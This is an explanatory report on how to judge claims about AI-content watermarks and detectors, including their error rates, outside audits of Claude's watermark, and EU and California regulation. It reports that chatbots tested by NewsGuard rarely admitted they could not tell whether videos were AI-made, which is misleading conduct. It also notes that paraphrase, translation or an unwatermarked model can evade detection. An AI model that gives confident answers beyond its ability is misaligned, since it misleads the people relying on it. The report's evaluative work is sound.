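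A buyer also needs to know which models' output a detector is meant to catch. OpenAI's 2024 image detector, which caught nearly all DALL·E 3 images, also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models. Those flags are errors if the buyer wants to know whether OpenAI's model made a picture. If the question is whether any AI made it, they are accidental hits, and the detector missed the other 90% to 95%. On an even mix of DALL·E 3 images and images from other models, it would catch little more than half.

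Watermarks have the same limitation because a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark (Srinivasan, 2024, *Detecting AI fingerprints*). A negative result from Claude's detector doesn't rule out that ChatGPT wrote the text, so it doesn't show that a person did.

### What a flag is worth

A buyer who has complete error rates still can't work out how often a flag is right without knowing what share of the checked texts carry the watermark. For example, if a publisher checks 10,000 submissions with a detector that has the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured on 200-token passages, it can expect to flag about 39% of the watermarked submissions and 1% of the others.

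| Marked texts among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 39 | 99 | 28% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 390 | 90 | 81% |

If *p* is the share of texts that are watermarked, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). At these rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when more than about 2.5% of the texts are watermarked. The vendor usually can't know that share for a particular school or newspaper, so the buyer has to estimate it. The detector also misses 61% of the watermarked texts in both rows.

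OpenAI's text classifier shows the same effect. OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the classifier correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The test used a "challenge set" of English texts, so the rates in a classroom may have differed. If they were the same and 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the classifier would have flagged 26 of those and 81 human-written ones, so only 24% of its flags would have been right.

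Its accuracy on those essays would have been 84.5%, lower than the 90% achieved by flagging nothing. On an even mix of human and AI essays, its accuracy would have been 58.5%.

OpenAI published both of its classifier's error rates instead of advertising an accuracy figure. It said that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, much worse in languages other than English, and unreliable on code. It also warned that people could edit text to evade the classifier and that nobody should use it as the main basis for a decision. OpenAI launched the classifier on 31 January 2023 and had withdrawn it by 20 July because of its "low rate of accuracy". The tool was poor, but the report was better than most, and a careful school could have used it to reject the classifier on the day it appeared.

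### How much AI content a detector exposes

A regulator may care less about individual flags than about how much AI content the countermeasure exposes overall. For that purpose, a high detection rate can mislead even when it is accurate, because it measures only the last of several steps.

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper receives 1,000 AI-written texts, 400 of them from one vendor. The vendor watermarks 90% of its output, so 360 of those texts start with a watermark. The watermark is still readable in 70% of the 360, or 252, when they reach the newspaper, and the vendor's detector finds 95% of those, or about 239. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate, but a newspaper that relies on this detector alone will miss about three-quarters of the AI text it receives.

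A perfect detector would raise the total only from 24% to 25%. If 90% of the watermarks survived editing instead of 70%, the total would rise to 31%. The regulator would therefore do better to ask how well watermarks survive editing than to ask about a small improvement in detection. Even 24% may be too high for texts whose writers want to hide their use of AI, because they can choose a model without a watermark.

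Coverage also changes over time. EU law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, and Anthropic has added its text watermark to older models in stages. Text that one of those models wrote in the summer may have no watermark, even though the model adds one now.

### Evidence about a method and evidence about a product

Method evidence comes from tests of a published technique, which anyone can run on open models, while deployment evidence comes from the system the vendor sells. Nemecek and colleagues think much of the public dispute over Claude's watermark came from confusing the two. A vendor can change a published method's strength, switch it off for predictable text, replace the keys or move the detection threshold, and any of these changes can alter the error rates.

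The same study can be deployment evidence for one company and method evidence for another. Google's comparison of user ratings, which Anthropic cites in support of Claude, covered nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant effect. This is deployment evidence for Gemini but only method evidence for Claude. Even for Gemini it has limits, because Google ran the comparison itself and published only aggregate results. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the comparison covered only the non-distortionary setting, which should preserve quality by design. If Claude uses a different setting, Claude users can learn little from Google's result.

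A test result on one model may not hold for another. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an outside audit of Claude, used a published test for detecting a watermark without the key. The test repeatedly prompts a model to complete a sentence with one of four words. If the model has a watermark with a fixed key, the same preceding tokens should tilt the choice in the same direction each time. The test found SynthID-Text on a small open model but found no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

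One possible reason is how the software handles repeated text. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a short run of tokens recurs, and the public code checks for repeats only within the model's answer. Desyatirikov changed the code to also count runs in the user's prompt. The watermark still worked, but the test could no longer detect it because the test puts the crucial tokens in the prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way. But the experiment shows that a test validated on one version of a method can miss another version completely, so a negative result on Claude would not have justified accusing Anthropic of leaving the watermark out.

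### Who could settle each claim

Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims about Claude's watermark by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can test some of them with public tools. Others can be tested only if the vendor cooperates, for example by providing a detector that returns a score, or pairs of outputs with and without the watermark. The rest need an auditor or a standard that does not yet exist. A claim's category can differ between the method and the deployed product, so the table gives both.

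| Subject | Vendors' assurance | Users' objection | To settle it for the method | To settle it for the deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | No practical effect | The watermark makes text and code worse | Anyone can test | Vendor must supply matched outputs |
| Hidden characters and extra tokens | None | – | Anyone can test | Anyone can test |
| Editing | Survives light editing, but not a full rewrite | Easy to remove, or impossible to escape | Anyone can test | Vendor must give access to a detector with scores |
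| Identity | No identifying information | Secretly identifies the user | The published method stores nothing about the user | Independent auditor must examine the keys |

Most of these claims need rewording before anyone can test them. "No practical effect on quality" becomes testable once someone specifies how large an effect would matter. Nemecek and colleagues decided in advance that watermarked answers had to win between 45% and 55% of blind comparisons to count as equal.

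The two objections about editing contradict each other, and research on the method supports neither. Paraphrase and translation weaken the watermark a great deal, while light edits mostly leave it readable. Anthropic says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", which is closer to the evidence but vague, because what remains may still be too weak to detect. A testable version, with invented numbers, would be that when 10% of the words in watermarked 400-token English news articles are replaced, the detector still finds at least 70% of the articles at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has opened its detector to approved organisations since Nemecek and colleagues wrote, so some outsiders may now be able to test such a statement.

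A vendor can let an auditor test its watermark without revealing the key. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the vendor gives the auditor a switch that turns the watermark on and off. The auditor collects text in both states and judges which set a disputed passage resembles more. The auditor could also use the switch to compare the quality of text with and without the watermark.

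Some problems would remain even if a vendor disclosed everything it could. Existing benchmarks use different passage lengths, edits and false-positive rates, so a watermark could pass one and fail another. Another problem is the risk of false accusations at scale, which OpenAI warned about in 2024. A regulator would also have no agreed protocol for comparing the published calibration of one vendor's detector with that of a competitor's.

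### One shared key or one per customer

Anthropic says that no one could recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat from its watermark or key. Unlike many marketing claims, this one is precise enough to be true or false, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

A watermark can identify a customer without containing a name, account number or other message. If a vendor gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a leaked memo by running the detector with every key and seeing which one matched. Tracing would need more text than ordinary detection, because each extra key is another chance of a false match. With 1,000 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, an unmarked memo would match about ten customers by accident. A vendor with 100,000 keys would have to set a far stricter threshold for each key. At the same overall false-positive rate, tracing a memo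 would then take roughly three to five times as much text as detecting a single shared key. Many short messages would be too short to trace, but most reports would be long enough.

Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key. The word choices look random in both cases to anyone without the key, and a "watermark found" result doesn't show how many keys the detector checked.

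An outsider might open two accounts and compare which words the model tends to choose after identical tokens. Desyatirikov's later results suggest that such tendencies can be detected. A redesigned test found a pattern in the word choices of Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no such pattern in September, but it showed a closely matching one (correlation 0.86) after Anthropic added the watermark. If the watermark causes these patterns, Claude can't be using a fresh key for every request, and different models probably share keys. The cause remains uncertain because the planned analysis of Fable was inconclusive and another watermarked model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no pattern. The Fable analysis was inconclusive because the model refused some prompts much more often than others.

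The assurance concerns every customer, so checking it requires someone to examine how the vendor creates and assigns its keys. Comparing accounts is not enough, because two accounts could share a key while the vendor gives separate keys only to customers it wants to watch. Finding different keys would not prove tracking either, since a vendor can use a small pool of keys for ordinary security reasons.

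### What a complete claim must state

Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that records the provider, the versions of the generator and detector, the period the key was in use, and the languages, lengths and edits that the test covered. The certificate reports the two kinds of error separately and allows an "inconclusive" result. The checklist below extends their proposal with the information a buyer needs for the calculations above. The example describes an invented text watermark.

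| A complete claim states | Example |
|---|---|
| What a positive result means | The text carries the watermark of Model X; a person may have written the original |
| Which system the vendor tested | Model X 3.1 as customers use it, detector 2.0, key in use since September 2026 |
| Which content | News articles and student essays; no code |
| Which lengths | 400 to 800 tokens |
| Which languages | English and German, with separate results |
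| What editing | None, and replacement of 10% of the words |
| The threshold and both error rates | At the published threshold, 1% false positives; 80% true positives unedited and 55% edited |
| How many results were inconclusive | 12% of marked texts and 8% of unmarked ones, all counted as "not flagged" in the rates above |
| How much output carries the watermark | 95% of prose and 30% of code |
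| What share of marked texts the vendor assumes when it says how often a flag is right | 5%, with a formula so that buyers can enter their own figure |
| Who ran the test, when, and what others can inspect | The vendor, in November 2026; test texts and scores available to buyers |

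## Checking a claim from outside, without the vendor's help

Anyone with an ordinary account can check whether a vendor's watermark adds hidden characters to text. Unicode, the standard that numbers written characters, includes some that are invisible on screen, but a short program can list every character in a reply. Replies taken straight from the API are best, because a web page or word processor may insert invisible characters. Finding an invisible character would not prove that it is a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues recall that people discovered such characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025, and that OpenAI called them a byproduct of training.

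Anthropic also says that its watermark uses no extra tokens. Business customers pay by the token, so they can compare the number of tokens billed with the length of the text they received, after allowing for any hidden reasoning they were charged for. These checks cost almost nothing, but they don't tell a buyer whether the detector works.

### Submitting known samples

To test a detector that the public can use, an outsider can submit files made with the vendor's generator and count the misses, then submit files made by people and count the false positives. If the detector misses 10 of 50 generated pictures, its true miss rate is probably between 10% and 34%, so a claim of 99% detection is wrong for pictures of that kind. Checking the false-positive rate takes far more files. If the detector flags none of 50 ordinary photographs, that rate could still be nearly 6%. Supporting a claimed rate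 of 0.1% would take about 3,000 photographs without one false positive, and few people would upload that many by hand.

In August 2026 the news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies that offer AI images, video or audio, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies did not appear to have a dedicated detector, although new rules in the EU and California had just taken effect. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Several of these tools were new, so a buyer should repeat the tests before relying on the results. In July, Reuters had reported that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after editing. According to the EBU, Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark was designed to survive common edits.

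### Posting marked files

Most people will never upload a picture to a detector, but they may see a label on social media if the platform reads the picture's mark. Indicator tested this labelling in 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings.

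Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

An AI-generated image can appear without a label even if the generator marked it. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator records an image's origin in an IPTC metadata field. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, evidently because they don't read that field. A tester can check whether the generator is at fault by reading the file's metadata just before posting it. If the record is there but no label appears, the generator marked the image, and either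 the upload removed the record or the platform didn't act on it.

### Running the published method on open models

Outsiders can't do the same with most watermarked text because the detectors are closed, but they can test the published method on a model they run themselves. Nemecek and colleagues did this with the public SynthID-Text code, in its non-distortionary setting, on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

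Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times. One answer carried the watermark. Another had no watermark but used the same random seed, the number that starts the model's sequence of random choices. The third, the control, had no watermark and a different seed. A model rarely writes the same answer twice, so a difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text means little unless it is larger than the difference between two unwatermarked runs.

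The researchers measured quality partly by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. They also had a language model choose the better answer in blind comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders in case it favoured whichever came first. For code, each model wrote ten programs for each of 364 problems, again with and without the watermark and with a changed seed. The researchers then counted how many programs passed their tests. They decided beforehand that a change of up to 5% in perplexity, or five percentage points in correct programs, would count as no practical difference.

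| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity change from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Perplexity change from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of watermarked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Correct programs with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
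| AUROC on full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC on code (0.5 is chance) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark affected prose no more than a new seed did. The judge rated most pairs a tie, and every quality measure stayed within the limits for both models.

The results for code were less even. Gemma's programs were correct 0.4 points more often with the watermark, which is well within chance. Llama's were correct 3.1 points less often, or about 113 fewer working programs out of 3,640, and a new seed caused no comparable drop. The 95% confidence interval for Llama excludes zero and extends just past the five-point limit, so by their own rule, Nemecek and colleagues did not establish that the watermark leaves Llama's code unharmed. They describe the loss as at most three points, but that is their best estimate, and the true loss could be somewhat higher.

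The detection rates are for a 1% false-positive rate, with a separate threshold for each passage length. Code was hard to detect partly because the programs were short; fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were also identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those pairs apart.

The experiment is strong evidence against users' claim that watermarking inevitably spoils code, since one model without measurable harm is enough to refute "inevitably". It can't confirm Anthropic's assurance about Claude, because the absence of much harm in two small models doesn't rule out harm in another. Claude and Gemini run the method with different settings, and they may also be more certain of the next word than a small model is, which would reduce the key's effect on word choice. The prompts were in English and a model judged the prose,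 so the results provide little evidence about other languages or about what human readers would notice.

Anthropic or Google could run the same comparison on its own system, and a regulator could reasonably ask for the results.

### Benchmarks of commercial detectors

Forensic detectors are easier to test from outside, because the tester can choose any material and needs no watermark. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) sent 100 images to five commercial detection services. The set contained 79 fakes they expected to be difficult, including face swaps and real photographs with small AI edits, and 21 authentic photographs. They applied the same threshold, a score of 0.5 out of 1, to every service.

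| Service | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.70 |

(Neural Defend returned no verdict on one fake.)

Hive caught fewer than a third of the fakes, but its AUROC shows that it usually scored a fake higher than a real photograph. Most of its scores for fakes were below 0.5, so a customer who can see the scores could catch many more by setting a lower threshold, although that threshold would need checking on other images. The perfect records on real photographs are weaker evidence than they look, because a service that wrongly flags 13% of photographs still has about a one in twenty chance of passing 21 in a row.

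Hive did far better in two other evaluations cited in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026). It classified 98% of 630 artworks correctly in one and all 200 images correctly in the other. The three results are compatible because Deshmukh and colleagues chose images to make detectors fail, and 78 of their 100 images were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. An insurer that receives small, compressed photographs should give more weight to their test than an art gallery should.

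Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words. The 495 human passages, by 99 authors, all date from before 2022, so language models are very unlikely to have written any of them. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of 297 passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each detector missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

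At least on long, unedited passages, these are good results for detectors that many people still judge by the failures of 2023. The results also depend partly on the tester's scoring rules. Pangram sometimes labels a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI, and Epoch AI counted that label on an AI passage as a miss. Counting it as a detection would have cut Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

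### Testing what the vendor promised

An outside test can produce alarming numbers without contradicting anything the vendor said. In *AI Fools Itself*, written for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three chatbots 20 false videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They asked each chatbot whether each video was real and whether AI had generated it. On copies without Sora's visible logo, xAI's Grok failed 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 77.5%, counting refusals to answer as failures. With the logo in place, Grok failed 30% of the time, ChatGPT 7.5% and Gemini never.

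OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, though the chatbot's failure looks especially bad because OpenAI also makes Sora. Google said it had announced verification only for content from its own AI, and Gemini did recognise all five images that NewsGuard made with Google's generator. The test therefore doesn't measure how well SynthID works. It does show a danger to the public, because people ask chatbots such questions anyway and the chatbots seldom disclosed that they couldn't answer. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

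Vendors may also object that an outsider tested the wrong product. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots through their APIs and found that they repeated misinformation, some of it about AI-generated images. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website. Full Fact pointed out that outsiders can't tell which version the apps use. Google's objection may be fair, but it ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the retest doesn't show what users saw before then. Testers can at least record the date, the model's name and how they accessed it, and save every answer.

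### Looking for a watermark without its key

Desyatirikov tested Claude's deployed watermark without the detector, but it took more than 13,000 answers in the main September run alone. His redesigned test asked Claude to write out a 40-digit number in a sentence and then pick plums, limes, dates or kiwis. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, that digit can affect which fruit Claude picks.

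On Claude Fable 5.1, the share of answers with the model's most common choice varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digit. It varied by only 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time, but by 59 points on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that also had no watermark. Models can have odd biases without a watermark, so the size of the effect can't establish whether a model is watermarked.

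Comparing a model with itself was more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12 points in September and 47 in November, after Anthropic had added it to the list of watermarked models. Desyatirikov could make this comparison only because he had tested the model before the change. By early December Anthropic listed a text watermark for every Claude model in its support table, so outsiders have largely lost the chance to collect a "before" sample from Claude. They can still collect one from vendors that haven't started watermarking. Even a clear result would show only that a watermark is present, and the buyer would still have no error rates.

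### A claim that carries its own proof

Some claims from an AI company can be checked with almost no trust in the company. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. The main one is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems whose running time grows far more slowly than exponentially. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't affect whether such a proof is valid. People still have to read the theorem to check that it means what the announcement implies.

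Such a proof would not settle whether the encryption that banks and governments use is still safe. Cryptographers would have to judge how the theorem relates to real systems, which a proof checker cannot do.

A watermark vendor can offer part of this kind of evidence, as Mistral did with its computer-checked proofs. A proof can bound how often a detector flags text written without the key, provided the key's numbers behave as if random. A school can't learn from the proof how many watermarked essays will still be detectable after students edit them, or whether the vendor runs the method the proof covers.

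### Where outside testing stops

Public detectors, such as OpenAI's, usually return a verdict without a score. A tester can count the misses but, unlike a Hive customer, can't see whether they were close to the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues note that detectors compute a score before reducing it to a verdict, so showing it to testers would be a product decision rather than a technical problem.

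A bigger obstacle to testing quality is that users can't turn Claude's watermark off, so they can't compare marked and unmarked answers from the same version of the model. Customers who say Claude has written worse since August may be noticing the watermark or another change to the model, or the writing may not have got worse.

Access also limits who can test text detection. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) wrote on 20 November that most people still had no way to test for Claude's watermark. Even public access doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the tests. *Abductive Corroboration*, published in July, found no evaluation of SynthID as OpenAI uses it, although OpenAI had added the watermark to its images two months earlier.

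Finally, a tester has to accept the vendor's terms. Google bans bulk checks by software, which makes it impractical to test the 3,000 photographs needed to support a 0.1% false-positive rate. OpenAI's API makes larger tests feasible. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* runs in the visitor's browser, so a journalist can examine a confidential file without sending it to the company. However, it reads only signed metadata, and its users must agree to Anthropic's Usage Policy. Anyone planning a large test should ask the vendor for written permission to run it and to publish the results, whatever they are.

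## When a firm's own certificate is enough

Where outsiders can't test a countermeasure, the law mostly accepts the vendor's own tests. Self-certification, a firm's own declaration that its product meets a rule or standard, is common and often harmless. The maker of an electric kettle can normally put the EU's CE mark on it without sending it to an outside laboratory, and American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. But the US aviation regulator let Boeing approve much of the 737 MAX itself, and two of those aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Self-certification is riskier for a detector of AI content than for a kettle, but less risky than for an airliner. To judge how risky it is, it helps to ask how quickly errors show, how cheaply outsiders can test the product, whether the harm can be undone, and whether the firm would lose more money than it gained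 from a false certificate.

### What the EU accepts

Article 50 of the AI Act requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but sets no error rate. The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted. The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that opinion the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them, but not Nvidia, ElevenLabs or xAI.

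Under Measure 4.2, signatories test their marks and detectors before launching a system and regularly afterwards, in conditions that resemble real use. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they use "internal benchmarks and industry best practices". They may bring in independent experts, especially to attack the watermark, but they don't have to.

A signatory that uses another company's watermark may also rely on that company's test results, but remains responsible for its own compliance. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as Google's partners in making AI content easier to identify. One set of Google's internal tests could therefore support several competitors' compliance records.

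In Measure 3.2, reliability means how well the detector separates the firm's own output from other content when nobody has altered either. Signatories measure errors on material of different lengths, sizes and subjects, using data they did not use in development as far as possible. This is close to what a buyer needs to know, but the Code sets no maximum error rate and does not require firms to report detection rates at a common false-positive rate. Its glossary defines "error rate" as the chance of misclassifying content as AI-generated, which on a literal reading covers only false alarms. A signatory could therefore report a low error rate for a detector that misses most marked text. Judging by the rest of the measure, the drafters seem to have wanted both kinds of error reported, so a regulator should ask for both.

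Robustness in Measure 3.3 covers ordinary changes, such as compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrase, translation and printing followed by scanning, and deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto something else. Each signatory chooses which attacks are plausible enough to test. OpenAI's text detector found 17% of marked passages after a quarter of the words had changed. The Code provides no way to tell whether that result passes, because it requires only what is feasible and in line with the state of the art. It also gives no number for effectiveness, which depends on whether people can reach the detector and understand its results. A study with real users is optional.

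The interoperability requirement is more concrete. A person with a suspicious picture doesn't know which firm's detector to try, so by 2 February 2027 signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a standard way to send a query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs and others can join
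- another arrangement that works comparably well

Outsiders will be able to see for themselves whether a firm has done this, unlike most of what the Code requires.

The detector must be free, except that firms with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of an expensive one. Firms must make the detector public for any content the public may see, but for now they may limit text watermark detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Anyone who runs a check can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a code that identifies the exact content, which should help in disputes over what a detector found.

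Signatories must also give regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". Google's public portal bans bulk checks, but researchers can now cite this commitment, which Google has signed. Google may offer them another route.

### Who reviews the firm's tests

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the authorities will concentrate on whether a firm that signs the Code has carried out its measures, and they may reduce a fine if it has. A firm that does not sign must show that its own approach complies, for example by comparing it with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information and access. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice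 can settle what Article 50 means.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product rules, supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An authority can act on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If the authority gives reasons, a signatory must hand over its compliance documents and give access to its marking and detection tools.

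This is a real check, but it comes after launch and only if an authority decides to make it. The documents the Code names for this purpose describe the compliance process "at a high-level". An authority can presumably also demand the test results, using its wider powers under EU product law. The Code's measures on testing do not require a signatory to publish its error rates, so a school or newspaper may learn nothing from a vendor's compliance.

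Enforcement has barely begun. The transition period for older systems ended only on 2 December, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Vendors can no longer use a system's age to excuse missing marks, but they can still leave computer code unmarked because the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty.

### California and C2PA

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reported that legislators had moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. They then rewrote it less than two months after it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the new version became law on 30 September and applied immediately. It drops the threshold of one million monthly users,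 so small providers must now comply too. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* says duties begin on 1 January 2027 for large online platforms and sites that host models for download, and on 1 January 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders.

A provider must put a hidden record of origin in the content and offer a free tool that reads it. The text of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the tool to accept files and links, show the origin data it finds, protect personal information and work without a visit to the provider's website. None of these requirements limits how often the tool may be wrong, and nobody has to test it. The provider must collect users' feedback on how well the tool works and consider it when trying to improve the tool.

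The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a provider without a working tool for a year would owe $1.825 million. Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). It is easy to prove that a tool is missing, but prosecuting a provider for a poor one will be much harder because the law doesn't define "poor." StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California has also created a state registry for AI auditors, but the transparency law's provisions on the tool don't require a provider to hire one.

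C2PA, the coalition behind the main standard for signed metadata, runs a conformance programme for products such as generators and cameras. To have a product recognised, a firm signs an agreement, explains how the product protects its signing keys, and submits evidence. Administrators from outside the firm review the application before the product goes on a public list. Approved certificate authorities can then issue the certificates the product needs to sign files. However, companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the coalition's steering committee and also sell products that need its approval.

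Conformance shows that a product creates and protects its records properly, but not that the records are true, since someone can use a conforming camera to photograph a fake image on a screen. The coalition can stop trusting a certificate authority that misbehaves, as browser makers have done with authorities that issue website certificates.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's AI Transparency Act | C2PA conformance programme |
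|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The AI Office and national authorities | The state | An industry coalition |
| Who tests the product | The firm | Nobody has to | The firm, which submits evidence |
| Who checks the firm | An authority, after launch, if it chooses | A public lawyer, by suing | Programme administrators, before listing |
| Maximum error rate | None | None | None; each signature is either valid or not |

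### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than others of their kind. In 2009, makers of most products could get it by reporting their own test results. To test how hard it was to cheat, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and submitted 20 fictitious products over nine months.

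The programme certified 15 of them, rejected two and had not responded on the other three, according to GAO's report of March 2010. The certified products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an "air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. The programme certified a computer monitor within half an hour.

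Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. In two of those cases, the programme had chosen the firm to do the checking, and GAO found that the control worked. In another, the investigators declared that their product met a safety standard for ozone, and no one asked for proof. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that requiring outside evidence achieves little if nobody looks at it.

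GAO's test shows how easily a fraudster could get the label, not how many real manufacturers abused it. Shortly before, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had tested 60 real Energy Star products, and 59 met the standard. Unlike GAO's imaginary companies, real manufacturers had brands to protect, and their competitors could buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use.

Within weeks of the report, the agencies ended the programme's automatic approval and began asking for full laboratory reports. From 2011 they required manufacturers to have products tested by accredited laboratories and certified by outside bodies. Those bodies also retest a share of the models each year. Without retesting, a manufacturer could send in a good sample and sell something worse.

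### TRUSTe and the sites that needed a seal

TRUSTe, an outside certifier, sold privacy seals to websites but relied heavily on what the sites told it, so its seal worked much like a self-certificate. In 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using results from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for spam, harmful downloads and similar abuses. He rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but SiteAdvisor had tested the sites for its own purposes, and the tests did not depend on which sites had a seal.

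Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, meaning that the firms that most want a certificate are often the ones that least deserve it. A well-known bookshop gains little from a privacy seal because people already trust it, while an unknown site that plans to spam its customers gains much more. If the certifier rejects few applicants, untrustworthy sites will be over-represented among those it certifies. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had stricter entry requirements and its sites were more trustworthy than average, so the problem was lax checking rather than seals themselves.

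The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so the higher risk of shops compared with hobby pages does not fully explain it. Nearly 95% of TRUSTe's sites were still fine, so having the seal did not mean a site was dishonest, but shoppers were wrong to treat it as a reason to trust one.

TRUSTe stated on its website that it reviewed every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had also skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. A proper review could easily cost more than that in staff time, so TRUSTe may have saved money by skipping them, even after paying the settlement.

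The EU Code could attract the same kind of applicant, since a company signs by sending in a form and nobody tests its detector first. There is no evidence that this has happened, and most of the largest vendors have signed. Still, a buyer should treat a little-known detection company's signature only as a promise to test its product.

### Boeing approves its own aircraft

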